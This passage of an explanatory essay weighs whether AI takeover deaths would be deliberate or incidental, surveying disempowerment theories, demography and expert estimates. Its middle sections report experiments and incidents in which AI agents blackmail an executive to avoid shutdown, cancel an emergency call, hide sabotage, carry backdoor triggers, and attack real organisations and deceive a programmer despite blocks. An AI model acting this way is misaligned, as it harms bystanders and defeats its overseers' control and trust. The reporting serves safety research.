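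One of the paper's authors replied that leaders might understand the warning and still carry on. A person might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over his domain afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the gains. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments might focus on visible emergencies, such as an industry close to collapse, while people slowly lost economic influence. The paper doesn't test this idea, but governments have often neglected slow problems in this way. Scientists warned about global warming for decades before most countries did much about it.

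Votes and money are also less useful if people no longer want to use them to stay in control. Kulveit argues that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence people much richer than themselves. He thinks Elon Musk, for example, picks up ideas from anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money. Davidson responds that people would own the AIs that produce culture. But those owners might only care about clicks, and could fill the internet with material that happens to make people more willing to hand over control.

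Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the argument and found it more persuasive than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who use slightly misaligned AIs get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable. They might decide, for example, that making paperclips because an AI wants to is as good a use of resources as any other. More careful people keep some influence by investing, but they are a shrinking minority. No AI has to seek power in this version, but for years the AIs would have to be too misaligned to serve people properly and still aligned enough not to take over. Davidson doubts that this could last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment.

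His objections seem strongest against the claim that every human would lose power. They are much less reassuring for people who own nothing. If a few hundred families kept control of the automated economy and didn't care what happened to anyone else, billions of people could starve even though humans were still in charge.

### Models and measurements from 2026

An economy might still need workers for a while as a source of money, even if it hardly needed their labour. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when that need would end. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but which investors can own and multiply like machinery. Workers' savings help to pay for automation at first, so automating too quickly could cut off some of its own funding. What Edhan and Hellman call automation breakaway happens when

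saving from capital + saving from artificial labour ≥ the investment that continued automation requires

Suppose the economy's total income is 100. Owners of capital and artificial labour get 40 and save 30% of it, which is 12. If further automation costs 15, they still need some of the workers' savings. Now suppose more automation reduces total income to 95 but raises the owners' income to 55. They save 16.5 and can pay the 15 themselves. This hypothetical example illustrates one of the paper's main results, which is that automation can become financially independent of workers even while it makes the economy slightly smaller.

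Breakaway would remove one natural limit on the production web, but it would not by itself make workers destitute. In the model, total labour income can shrink because there are fewer human jobs, even as the remaining jobs pay more on average. People who lost their jobs would still need something to live on. Edhan and Hellman's paper is about how automation finances itself, so it doesn't establish whether the owners would share their income or whether anyone would run short of food.

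In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in how people already use AI. Two of the four authors had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. The team used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the risk that it would give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of seriously distorting a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

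In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. The high ratings are more worrying for Kulveit's thesis than the increase, because a company that trains its AI to please users could end up encouraging them to hand over their judgement. The increase could have other explanations, such as a change in who was leaving ratings. The study also measured a much smaller loss of control, such as letting Claude write a message to a girlfriend, than the loss of votes or land that the thesis describes.

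Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kulveit's describe many ways in which one loss of control causes the next, but none in which people notice and resist. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a rumour that a bank is about to fail. Customers who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail even if it was sound. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise organise against it long before it could do so. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about mass death, because Jedlička expects serious social conflict, and a war over automation could also kill many people.

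### Could births fall to almost nothing?

In 2025 Subhash Kak, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Oklahoma State University (World Economic Forum, *Subhash Kak*), made a widely reported prediction that the population would decline without hunger or war. He told The Sun, a British tabloid, that AI would be devastating for society (Yardbarker, *Tech Professor Issues Stark Warning*). He expects people to stop having children because those children would grow up to be unemployed. NDTV quotes him as saying that the world's population could fall to "as low as just 100 million people" in "2300 or 2380".

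Kak attributed the figure to demographers he didn't name. He pointed to falling populations in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, but added that he wasn't saying these trends would continue.

The arithmetic is possible. Suppose every woman in the world had one child. About 49 of every 100 babies are girls, and a few of them die before they can have children, so each generation would be about 48% as large as the one before. Starting from 8.2 billion people, six generations would leave

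8.2 billion × 0.48⁶ ≈ 100 million

At 30 years per generation, this would take about 180 years. The table repeats the calculation for other birth rates.

| Children per woman | Roughly where this applies | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | South Korea in 2024 | 130 years |
| 1.0 | China | 180 years |
| 1.4 | European Union | 330 years |
| 1.6 | United States | 500 years |
| 1.8 | The world in 2100, in the UN's projection | 900 years |

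The world isn't close to the first rows yet. Women now have about 2.2 children on average, and there are so many young people that the population would grow for decades even if that number fell quickly. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, with 10.2 billion people in 2100. In 2020, a research group at the University of Washington projected an earlier and lower peak, but still expected 8.8 billion people in 2100. If the world followed the UN's path to its peak, women would then have to average about 1.1 children for more than two centuries for the population to fall to 100 million by 2300.

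Demographers who look that far ahead usually present scenarios instead of forecasts. In 2004 the UN published projections to 2300 that ranged from 2.3 billion to 36 billion people. Basten, Lutz and Scherbov calculated in 2013 that if the whole world settled at about 1.5 children per woman, a typical European level at the time, there would be between 2.3 and 2.9 billion people in 2200. Another century at that rate would leave somewhat under a billion. The population would therefore fall to Kak's figure only if birth rates stayed well below that European level everywhere for many generations.

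Some groups would probably be exceptions to a worldwide decline. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community. Eight more doublings would bring them to about 100 million in 160 years. That trend is unlikely to continue unchanged, but a small group that kept having many children could end a worldwide decline on its own. The Amish are also among the people least likely to let AI change how they live.

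### Does automation affect how many children people have?

The population trends that Kak mentions are poor evidence about AI because they started long before it could have caused them. In the 1970s, Japan's birth rate fell below the level needed to replace its population, and South Korea's followed in the 1980s. South Korea now has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, but it had very few when its families became small. Demographers usually attribute these declines to contraception, women's education and careers, later marriage, and the cost of housing and schooling.

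Economists have studied how industrial robots affect births. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella compared regions of the United States and found that robots reduced births to married couples but increased births outside marriage, leaving the overall rate about the same. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz studied regions in six European countries, where robots seemed to lower birth rates in heavily industrial regions and less educated ones, while prosperous, well-educated regions may have seen a slight rise. These studies support part of Kak's reasoning, since people who lose secure work may put off having children. They don't suggest a worldwide collapse, though an AI that replaced nearly all workers could have much larger effects than factory robots.

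AI companions might reduce births by replacing human partners. The idea is speculative, but technology and entertainment have changed family size before. In Brazil, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea found that women had fewer children in areas that received a television network whose soap operas were full of small families. But in Germany, Billari, Giuntella and Stella found that faster internet increased births among highly educated women, perhaps because they could work from home.

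AI could also make people more or less likely to form relationships. Some of the users whom Sharma and colleagues describe relied heavily on Claude to pursue another person. They asked it for word-for-word romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending each one, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Someone who spends every evening with an artificial girlfriend, however, might never look for a human one. Companion apps became popular only in the early 2020s, and many of their users are young, so it will be years before researchers can compare how many children users and non-users eventually have.

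## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

Researchers can observe what today's models do when harming someone would help the model, though nobody can observe a superintelligence deciding what to do with people. Most of the evidence from today's models comes from language models working as agents, which means they can take actions such as sending emails and running programs as well as answer questions. We can sort this evidence with a broader version of the survival test, which asks whether the model's plan would still have worked if it had harmed nobody.

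### Letting an executive die

*Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the most direct experiment on killing as a means. The researchers gave 16 models jobs handling email at fictional companies, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

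The researchers then gave the models a chance to let Kyle die. He was stuck in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and an automatic call to the emergency services had to pass through the model. The model could cancel such calls in case of a drill or false alarm. Its instructions forbade it to misuse this power, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) reports that the models cancelled the call in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. DeepSeek-R1 had blackmailed Kyle less often than Claude Opus 4 but let him die more often, so how often a model does one kind of harm may not predict how often it does another.

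Kyle's death was a means by the survival test, because he would have replaced the model if he had lived. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that cancelling the call "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe". A model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually caused its behaviour, so control runs are better evidence. In the controls, where nobody threatened to replace the models, none of them blackmailed anyone, and only one run, of Llama 4 Maverick, leaked company secrets. Ward and colleagues use a similar method, in which they guarantee an outcome and check whether the AI's behaviour changes. The result suggests that blackmail was a means of avoiding replacement. The controls covered blackmail and leaks, not the server-room test, so they are only indirect evidence that Kyle's death was also a means.

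One result fits the theory of instrumental goals less well. An agent that wants to keep running only to promote American industry should accept a successor that has the same goal and would pursue it better. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the emails promised such a successor, and models still blackmailed Kyle. Claude Opus 4 wrote that it could not verify the claim about the successor's goals, which is a reasonable concern for an agent trying to achieve its goal. But the models might also have been imitating characters in human writing, who usually resist death when they face it.

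### Was the test too contrived?

Anthropic itself called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived" (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The scenarios made the models choose between failing and causing harm. In some blackmail runs, the emails showed that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, which ruled out the most obvious harmless response. The researchers also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later. A model that has just read about an affair, or about an alarm it can cancel, may assume that it is supposed to use that information.

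These are good reasons not to treat 60% as a forecast, but weaker reasons to dismiss the result, because the researchers were looking for an act so serious that models would refuse it even under pressure, and most of the models did not refuse this one. The behaviour also does not seem to come only from uncertainty about the rules. According to VentureBeat, explicit instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs against them cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

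The models may also have suspected that Kyle did not exist. When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Salib infers that models might behave worse in real life than in experiments. That is possible, but the researchers did not choose which runs Claude regarded as real, so whatever made it suspicious in some runs could also have made it more careful.

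### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of zero in this evaluation for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The company now thinks the earlier models' blackmail came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of agents using tools.

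Anthropic first trained a model on examples of it refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests. This only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a person facing a dilemma, produced the same improvement even though they were quite unlike the tests. This is encouraging because nobody can train a model on every situation in which an AI might gain from someone's death. But Anthropic also says its checks cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

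The perfect scores are for the blackmail scenario only and do not cover the server room scenario. There is also some doubt about what they measure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason more carefully, repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. It found no harmful actions in any of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. The original scenarios have been online since June 2025, so newer models may have read about them in training. A model that recognises the blackmail scenario could behave well in it without being any safer in other situations.

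Researchers who wrote new scenarios found new problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies. In one scenario, an AI company planned to remove a model's ability to describe its own inner states, and the agent working on the project had objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Eleven other models interfered and hid it only once in a total of 220 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly. In one run of another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a payment to himself. In a different run, it warned the investors without telling him.

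Nobody's life was at stake in these scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so the rates can't be used to rank models. The motives are more informative. Gemini interfered because it thought the experiment would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent, and GPT-5.5 warned the investors because it thought they were victims of fraud. An AI could harm people as a means to a goal that sounds admirable, and developers who tested only for self-preservation would miss this risk.

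### Hostility learned from bad code

Killing Kyle does not seem to have been a goal in itself for any of these models. The closest result to hostility came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples did not mention harming people. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and one expressed a wish to kill people who were dangerous to the model. On a longer list of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

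Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a lesson on computer security. Neither group gave the hostile answers. Those answers therefore depended on both the insecure code and the model giving it to someone who had not asked for it and might be harmed.

The hostility could also be hidden. When the team trained a model to write insecure code only if a particular phrase appeared in the request, it gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it. Developers who did not know the phrase would have concluded that the model was harmless.

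Researchers have offered two main explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training of this kind erodes the model's earlier safety training, which had been suppressing hostile answers the model could already give. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, offers a more specific explanation. It reports a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, and strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave. On this account, training on insecure code leads the model to play a villain. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect. The two explanations are compatible, because safety training may work partly by determining which character the model plays.

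Something similar can happen without anyone choosing bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged safety research. Most of the deception and sabotage disappeared when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable. As with the security lesson, the model's behaviour depended less on what it had done than on whether doing it was wrong in that context.

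These results weaken Eden's 2016 claim that hostile AI is very unlikely to appear spontaneously, because the models expressed hostility that nobody had asked for. But a few hostile sentences in answer to a question are very different from a lasting wish for people to die. The hostile AI most likely to cause extinction would have to keep that wish in every situation, plan around it for years and search for survivors. A model that a few hundred examples can turn back into a polite assistant is not much like that, although it could still do serious damage if it had real tools while it was acting hostile.

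### Overfishing, runaway goals and instrumental reasoning

Experiments on side effects have mostly used games and imaginary tasks. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), language models played five fishers who shared a lake. The lake held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit. The fishers could therefore take 10 tons each every month forever. If they took 12 each, the 40 tons left after the first month would grow to 80, and the 20 tons left after the second would grow to 40. They would empty the lake in the third month.

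Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed. The researchers suggest that the models may have failed to work out the long-term effects of everyone taking too much. The models did better when the researchers reminded them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a sustainable amount, so the collapse was at least partly an unforeseen side effect. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at working out consequences.

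*BioBlue* (2025) gave language models long, simple tasks, such as keeping a quantity close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they then kept increasing the quantity, or pursued one of two goals and neglected the other, and they usually did not recover. This behaviour only superficially resembles that of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which achieves its goal, whereas the models failed to follow their instructions to keep the quantity steady.

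*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tested instrumental goals more directly, using 76 tasks that let a model express aims such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged the answers. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward when it succeeds, expressed such aims about twice as often as models trained on human preferences. This seemed to support the prediction that models that are better at pursuing goals would also seek power.

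In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same tasks but followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model gave instrumental answers to 19 of the 76 tasks (25.0%) before reinforcement learning, 35 (46.1%) early in it, and 9 (11.8%) at the end. A larger version of the model also finished lower than it started. If the team had stopped testing early in reinforcement learning, it would have concluded that this training makes instrumental answers more common.

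The exact figures are uncertain, because two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of the answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The model was rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which gave it few opportunities to benefit from gathering resources. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, an answer that contains instrumental reasoning does not show that the model has a corresponding goal. Their study is good evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. The resource argument remains almost untested, because none of these models had real resources to take.

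### What agents did to real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They broke in to find this out, but any damage to Hugging Face was a side effect, because they would have learned just as much without harming the company.

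The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that this focus on scoring might come from scoring programs that don't detect cheating. Such a program rewards cheating like any other success, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes this as a hypothesis about the Hugging Face attack, and nobody has confirmed it. The hypothesis fits the earlier finding that models which learn to cheat start to misbehave in other ways.

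The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, which could use the internet to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a real programmer to accept harmful code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

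AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the exercise, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Mistakes in the set-up had led some of them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but others that had all the instructions they needed behaved the same way. The most serious plan depended on the programmer believing the lie, and it failed when the programmer saw through it. The deception was therefore a means of completing the exercise, but the plan did not require the programmer to suffer.

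In four other incidents, Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, although they had been told they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it instead blamed recklessness and what it called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to escape oversight.

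The most worrying case was Mythos 5, which released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the company as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear rule would have helped.

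In October, AISI and Anthropic returned to the incident involving the programmer. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not change how often the model attacked. When researchers asked whether the attack would be harmful, the model agreed that it would, and then went ahead. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the incident, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

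It is hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. Its claims to be in a simulation look more like an excuse than a reason for its behaviour, since it behaved in much the same way when it had evidence that it was not in one. In 2025, Claude blackmailed Kyle much more often when it called the situation real, whereas in 2026 Mythos 5 attacked while calling its situation simulated. What a model says about whether it is in a test is a poor guide to how it will behave.

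OpenAI's public list of incidents had reached 19 by October, according to Financiarul. In one, a government website blocked a model's request for data on hospital beds, and the model persisted until it had downloaded 24 years of data. At several stages it wrote in its notes that this might be unethical, but it did not stop. In another, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, partly on the grounds that someone would probably steal the money anyway.

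Lawyers would call much of this recklessness. The agents suspected that they might be doing harm and did not need to do any, so the harm was a side effect that they at least partly foresaw. This is the strongest evidence from today's systems for the by-product view. But most of these agents were working on hacking exercises, often without the safeguards used in the public versions. An agent told to attack computers is much more likely to attack the wrong one than an agent told to plan a harvest.

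### Recorded deaths

None of the investigations linked these incidents to a death, but people have died in other incidents involving AI. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases in 2025 for fatal or nearly fatal incidents. The largest group, more than 50 incidents, involved robots, but many of the robots were industrial or surgical machines not controlled by AI. Well over 30 incidents were fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving cars. Most of the cars were Teslas, and it is often unclear whether the driver had turned on Autopilot.

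About 15 incidents involved military systems, and in almost all of them a person decided to attack. The possible exceptions are Kargu-2 drones in Libya and KUB-BLA drones that Russia used in Ukraine, which may have chosen their own targets. Other people died after following bad directions from navigation apps. In India, villagers reportedly starved after faults in a biometric identity system interfered with their welfare benefits. That case resembles the structural pathway on a very small scale, because a system that nobody designed to hurt people disrupted their access to food.

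Tuovinen found two cases in which people suspected that a chatbot had driven someone to suicide. Families have since made more such claims. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. A chatbot may encourage a desperate person only because it tends to be agreeable, so these deaths, if chatbots contributed to them, may also have been side effects.

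None of the incidents in the survey involved an AI killing someone to protect itself or its goals. The number of deaths is also tiny compared with the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads every year. The databases rely heavily on news reports and public submissions, so they will have missed some cases, and they include others in which the AI may have played no part. They are a reasonable guide to how AI has killed people so far, but a few dozen car accidents are no evidence of what an AI would do if it could kill millions.

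### Can we extrapolate to far more capable systems?

The server-room test alone refutes the claim that a model would let someone die only if it hated them or had orders to do it. Estimating how often a much more capable system would do the same is far harder, even if that system had the same motives.

One problem is that rare behaviour is hard to rule out. Suppose a model would do something terrible in 1.5% of runs. The chance that it would behave well in 200 runs in a row is

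0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

200 runs without a failure are only moderately good evidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million runs without a failure. Companies run far more tasks than that, and a single failure could cause mass death if the AI had the power to kill on a large scale.

Present behaviour is also weak evidence about motives that would matter only later. An AI that cannot defeat humanity has nothing to gain by trying, whatever its goals. The absence of takeover attempts therefore does not distinguish a model that cares about people from an indifferent one that knows it would fail. Stronger models may get better at recognising tests, which would make good results less reassuring as the models became able to do more harm.

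There is also no steady trend from which to predict how future models will behave. Mythos 5 showed more biased reasoning than Anthropic's less capable models, which might suggest that capability makes the problem worse. But in a simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic. Changes in training seem to have mattered at least as much as capability. The improvement is difficult to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

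More capable agents might also do a different kind of harm. When the programmer stood in its way, Mythos 5 tried deception, the best method it had found. People might one day try to shut down factories run by an agent that is just as persistent and far more powerful. The incidents of 2026 give us some reason to think that the agent would keep the factories running even if it knew they were killing people, but we can't tell from them whether it would also kill the people who tried to stop it.

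## How likely do experts think each pathway is?

No AI takeover has happened, so any estimate of how many people one would kill, or how, is a judgement. Thousands of researchers have estimated the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, but very few have said how much of it comes from deliberate killing rather than side effects. The most detailed attempts are in blog posts and comments.

### Greenblatt's breakdown

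Greenblatt divides up the risk in his notes for Redwood Research. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and puts the chance of human extinction after that at about 25%. He also expects about half of the people now alive to die. This second figure is an average over very different outcomes. In the 25% of cases that end in extinction everyone dies, and in the other 75% he expects about 35% of people to die:

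0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt's figures assume a takeover, so to get the risk as it stands today, we have to multiply them by the chance of a takeover. If that chance were 20%, they would imply a 5% chance of extinction.

He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He defines death broadly. For example, he would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains without their consent so that they approved of it. The estimates would be slightly lower for someone who considers those people alive.

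For deaths from industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with the chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which he puts at 85%. A slight motive might not be enough, perhaps because several AIs were racing one another. He gives that a 20% chance, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs would have a much stronger motive. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

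0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

In the other 28% of cases, industry would kill a large fraction of humanity. He rounds this down to 25%, partly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He thinks everyone would die in 15% of cases.

He gives a 4% chance that people go extinct because an AI actively wants to kill them or do something equivalent to them. He gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself, including killing people to hold on to power, causes extinction if industrial expansion has not already done so. That is 5% of the remaining 85%, or about 4%.

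| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 65% |
| Gaining or keeping power | 4.25% | 18% |
| Wanting people dead | 4% | 17% |
| Total | 23.25%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25% | 100% |

On these numbers, about two-thirds of the extinction risk is incidental, though the division is approximate. Greenblatt's first category includes AIs killing people who are mildly in the way of their industry, and some of those killings would be deliberate. His second category includes bystanders, whose deaths would be a side effect.

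Deliberate killing accounts for a larger share of deaths than of extinctions. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. He expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people in the cases where expansion does not cause extinction, or about 21% overall. Some people are counted in both figures, but side effects would probably cause only a little over half of the deaths.

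The two-thirds figure also depends heavily on that first 85%. One commenter on the post put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. He thought an AI that had escaped human control was unlikely to have learned the right kind of concern in training, and he based most of his estimate on possible trade with aliens. If we replace 85% with 15% and keep the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning, expansion would cause extinction in about 47% of takeovers and account for almost 90% of the extinction risk. If an AI were certain to care slightly, expansion would cause extinction in about 8% of takeovers and account for about half of the risk. People who disagree about whether an AI would care will therefore also disagree about whether extinction would be deliberate, even if they agree about everything else.

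### Is indifference the main danger?

In his reply to Soares, Christiano ranked the causes without giving each a number, and put conflict between AIs first. He also listed weak AIs that kill people to win, and AIs with preferences that are bad for people, such as impatience or dislike. He considered it possible that an AI that doesn't care about people would kill them for their resources, but less likely than any of the other causes.

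Christiano and Greenblatt sort the cases differently, which makes their views look more opposed than they are. Suppose two AIs race to build factories and people starve because neither AI can slow down without falling behind. Christiano would call this a conflict, while Greenblatt includes it in industrial expansion. Under the survival test, the deaths are a side effect whichever label is used. Christiano's ranking is therefore evidence that he doubts an AI would be completely indifferent, but it isn't evidence that he expects most of the deaths to be deliberate.

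Greenblatt's 28% consists of a 15% chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people and a 13% chance that they have one but it isn't enough. If both are equally likely to end in extinction, AIs with no such motive, like the one in the paperclip story, account for about 8 of his 23 percentage points of extinction risk, or about a third. He and Christiano still disagree, because 8 points is more than he gives to either of the other two categories.

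Christiano and Greenblatt also both give a figure of about 50%, but for different things. Christiano means the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, whereas Greenblatt means the average share of people it would kill. Christiano has since become more worried about a takeover happening soon. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. That statement doesn't revise his ranking of what would kill people after a loss of control.

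Another of Greenblatt's critics expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. He thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely, and compares superintelligence to airliner accidents. Most of these kill nobody, he says, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His overall forecast, without assuming a takeover, is as follows:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
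| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

The critic does not show how he gets from these figures to 89%, but the arithmetic works if the first two rows are the takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the second:

(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) / 37 ≈ 89%

This would leave out any takeover that killed almost no one. If a fifth of the cases in the third row were takeovers of that kind, the average would fall to about two-thirds. He also thinks a larger share of the deaths would be deliberate than Greenblatt does, because he expects people to resist any industry that threatened their lives and the AI to exterminate them for resisting.

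### What AI safety researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. The catastrophe did not have to kill anyone, because the term also covered futures in which humanity survived but fell permanently and drastically short of its potential.

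The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These total less than 100% because medians of separate answers don't have to sum to 100%. Respondents disagreed a great deal despite the similar medians. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (selecting answers at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about a fair die).

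It would be useful to sort these answers by intent, but the scenarios do not allow it.

| Scenario | Would any killing be deliberate? |
|---|---|
| One AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly takes over the world | It could be either, since "hostile" goals may just be incompatible with human ones |
| Many AIs that learned to seek influence in training escape control | It could be either |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose influence | Nobody has to die |
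| AI worsens a war between humans | Some of it, but many civilian deaths would be side effects |
| People intentionally misuse AI | Usually, though the users might not intend a catastrophe |

The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%. We can conclude only that they expected AIs to cause about half of these catastrophes by gaining influence at people's expense. The survey is also old, from more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. By then, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the first scenario since entering the field.

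### How high is the overall risk?

More recent surveys usually ask for a single figure. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The median estimate on the main risk question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

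*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. A researcher who was certain that AI would kill nobody, but thought it had a one in ten chance of ruling over us forever, would answer 10%. Headlines that report such an answer as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone are therefore wrong.

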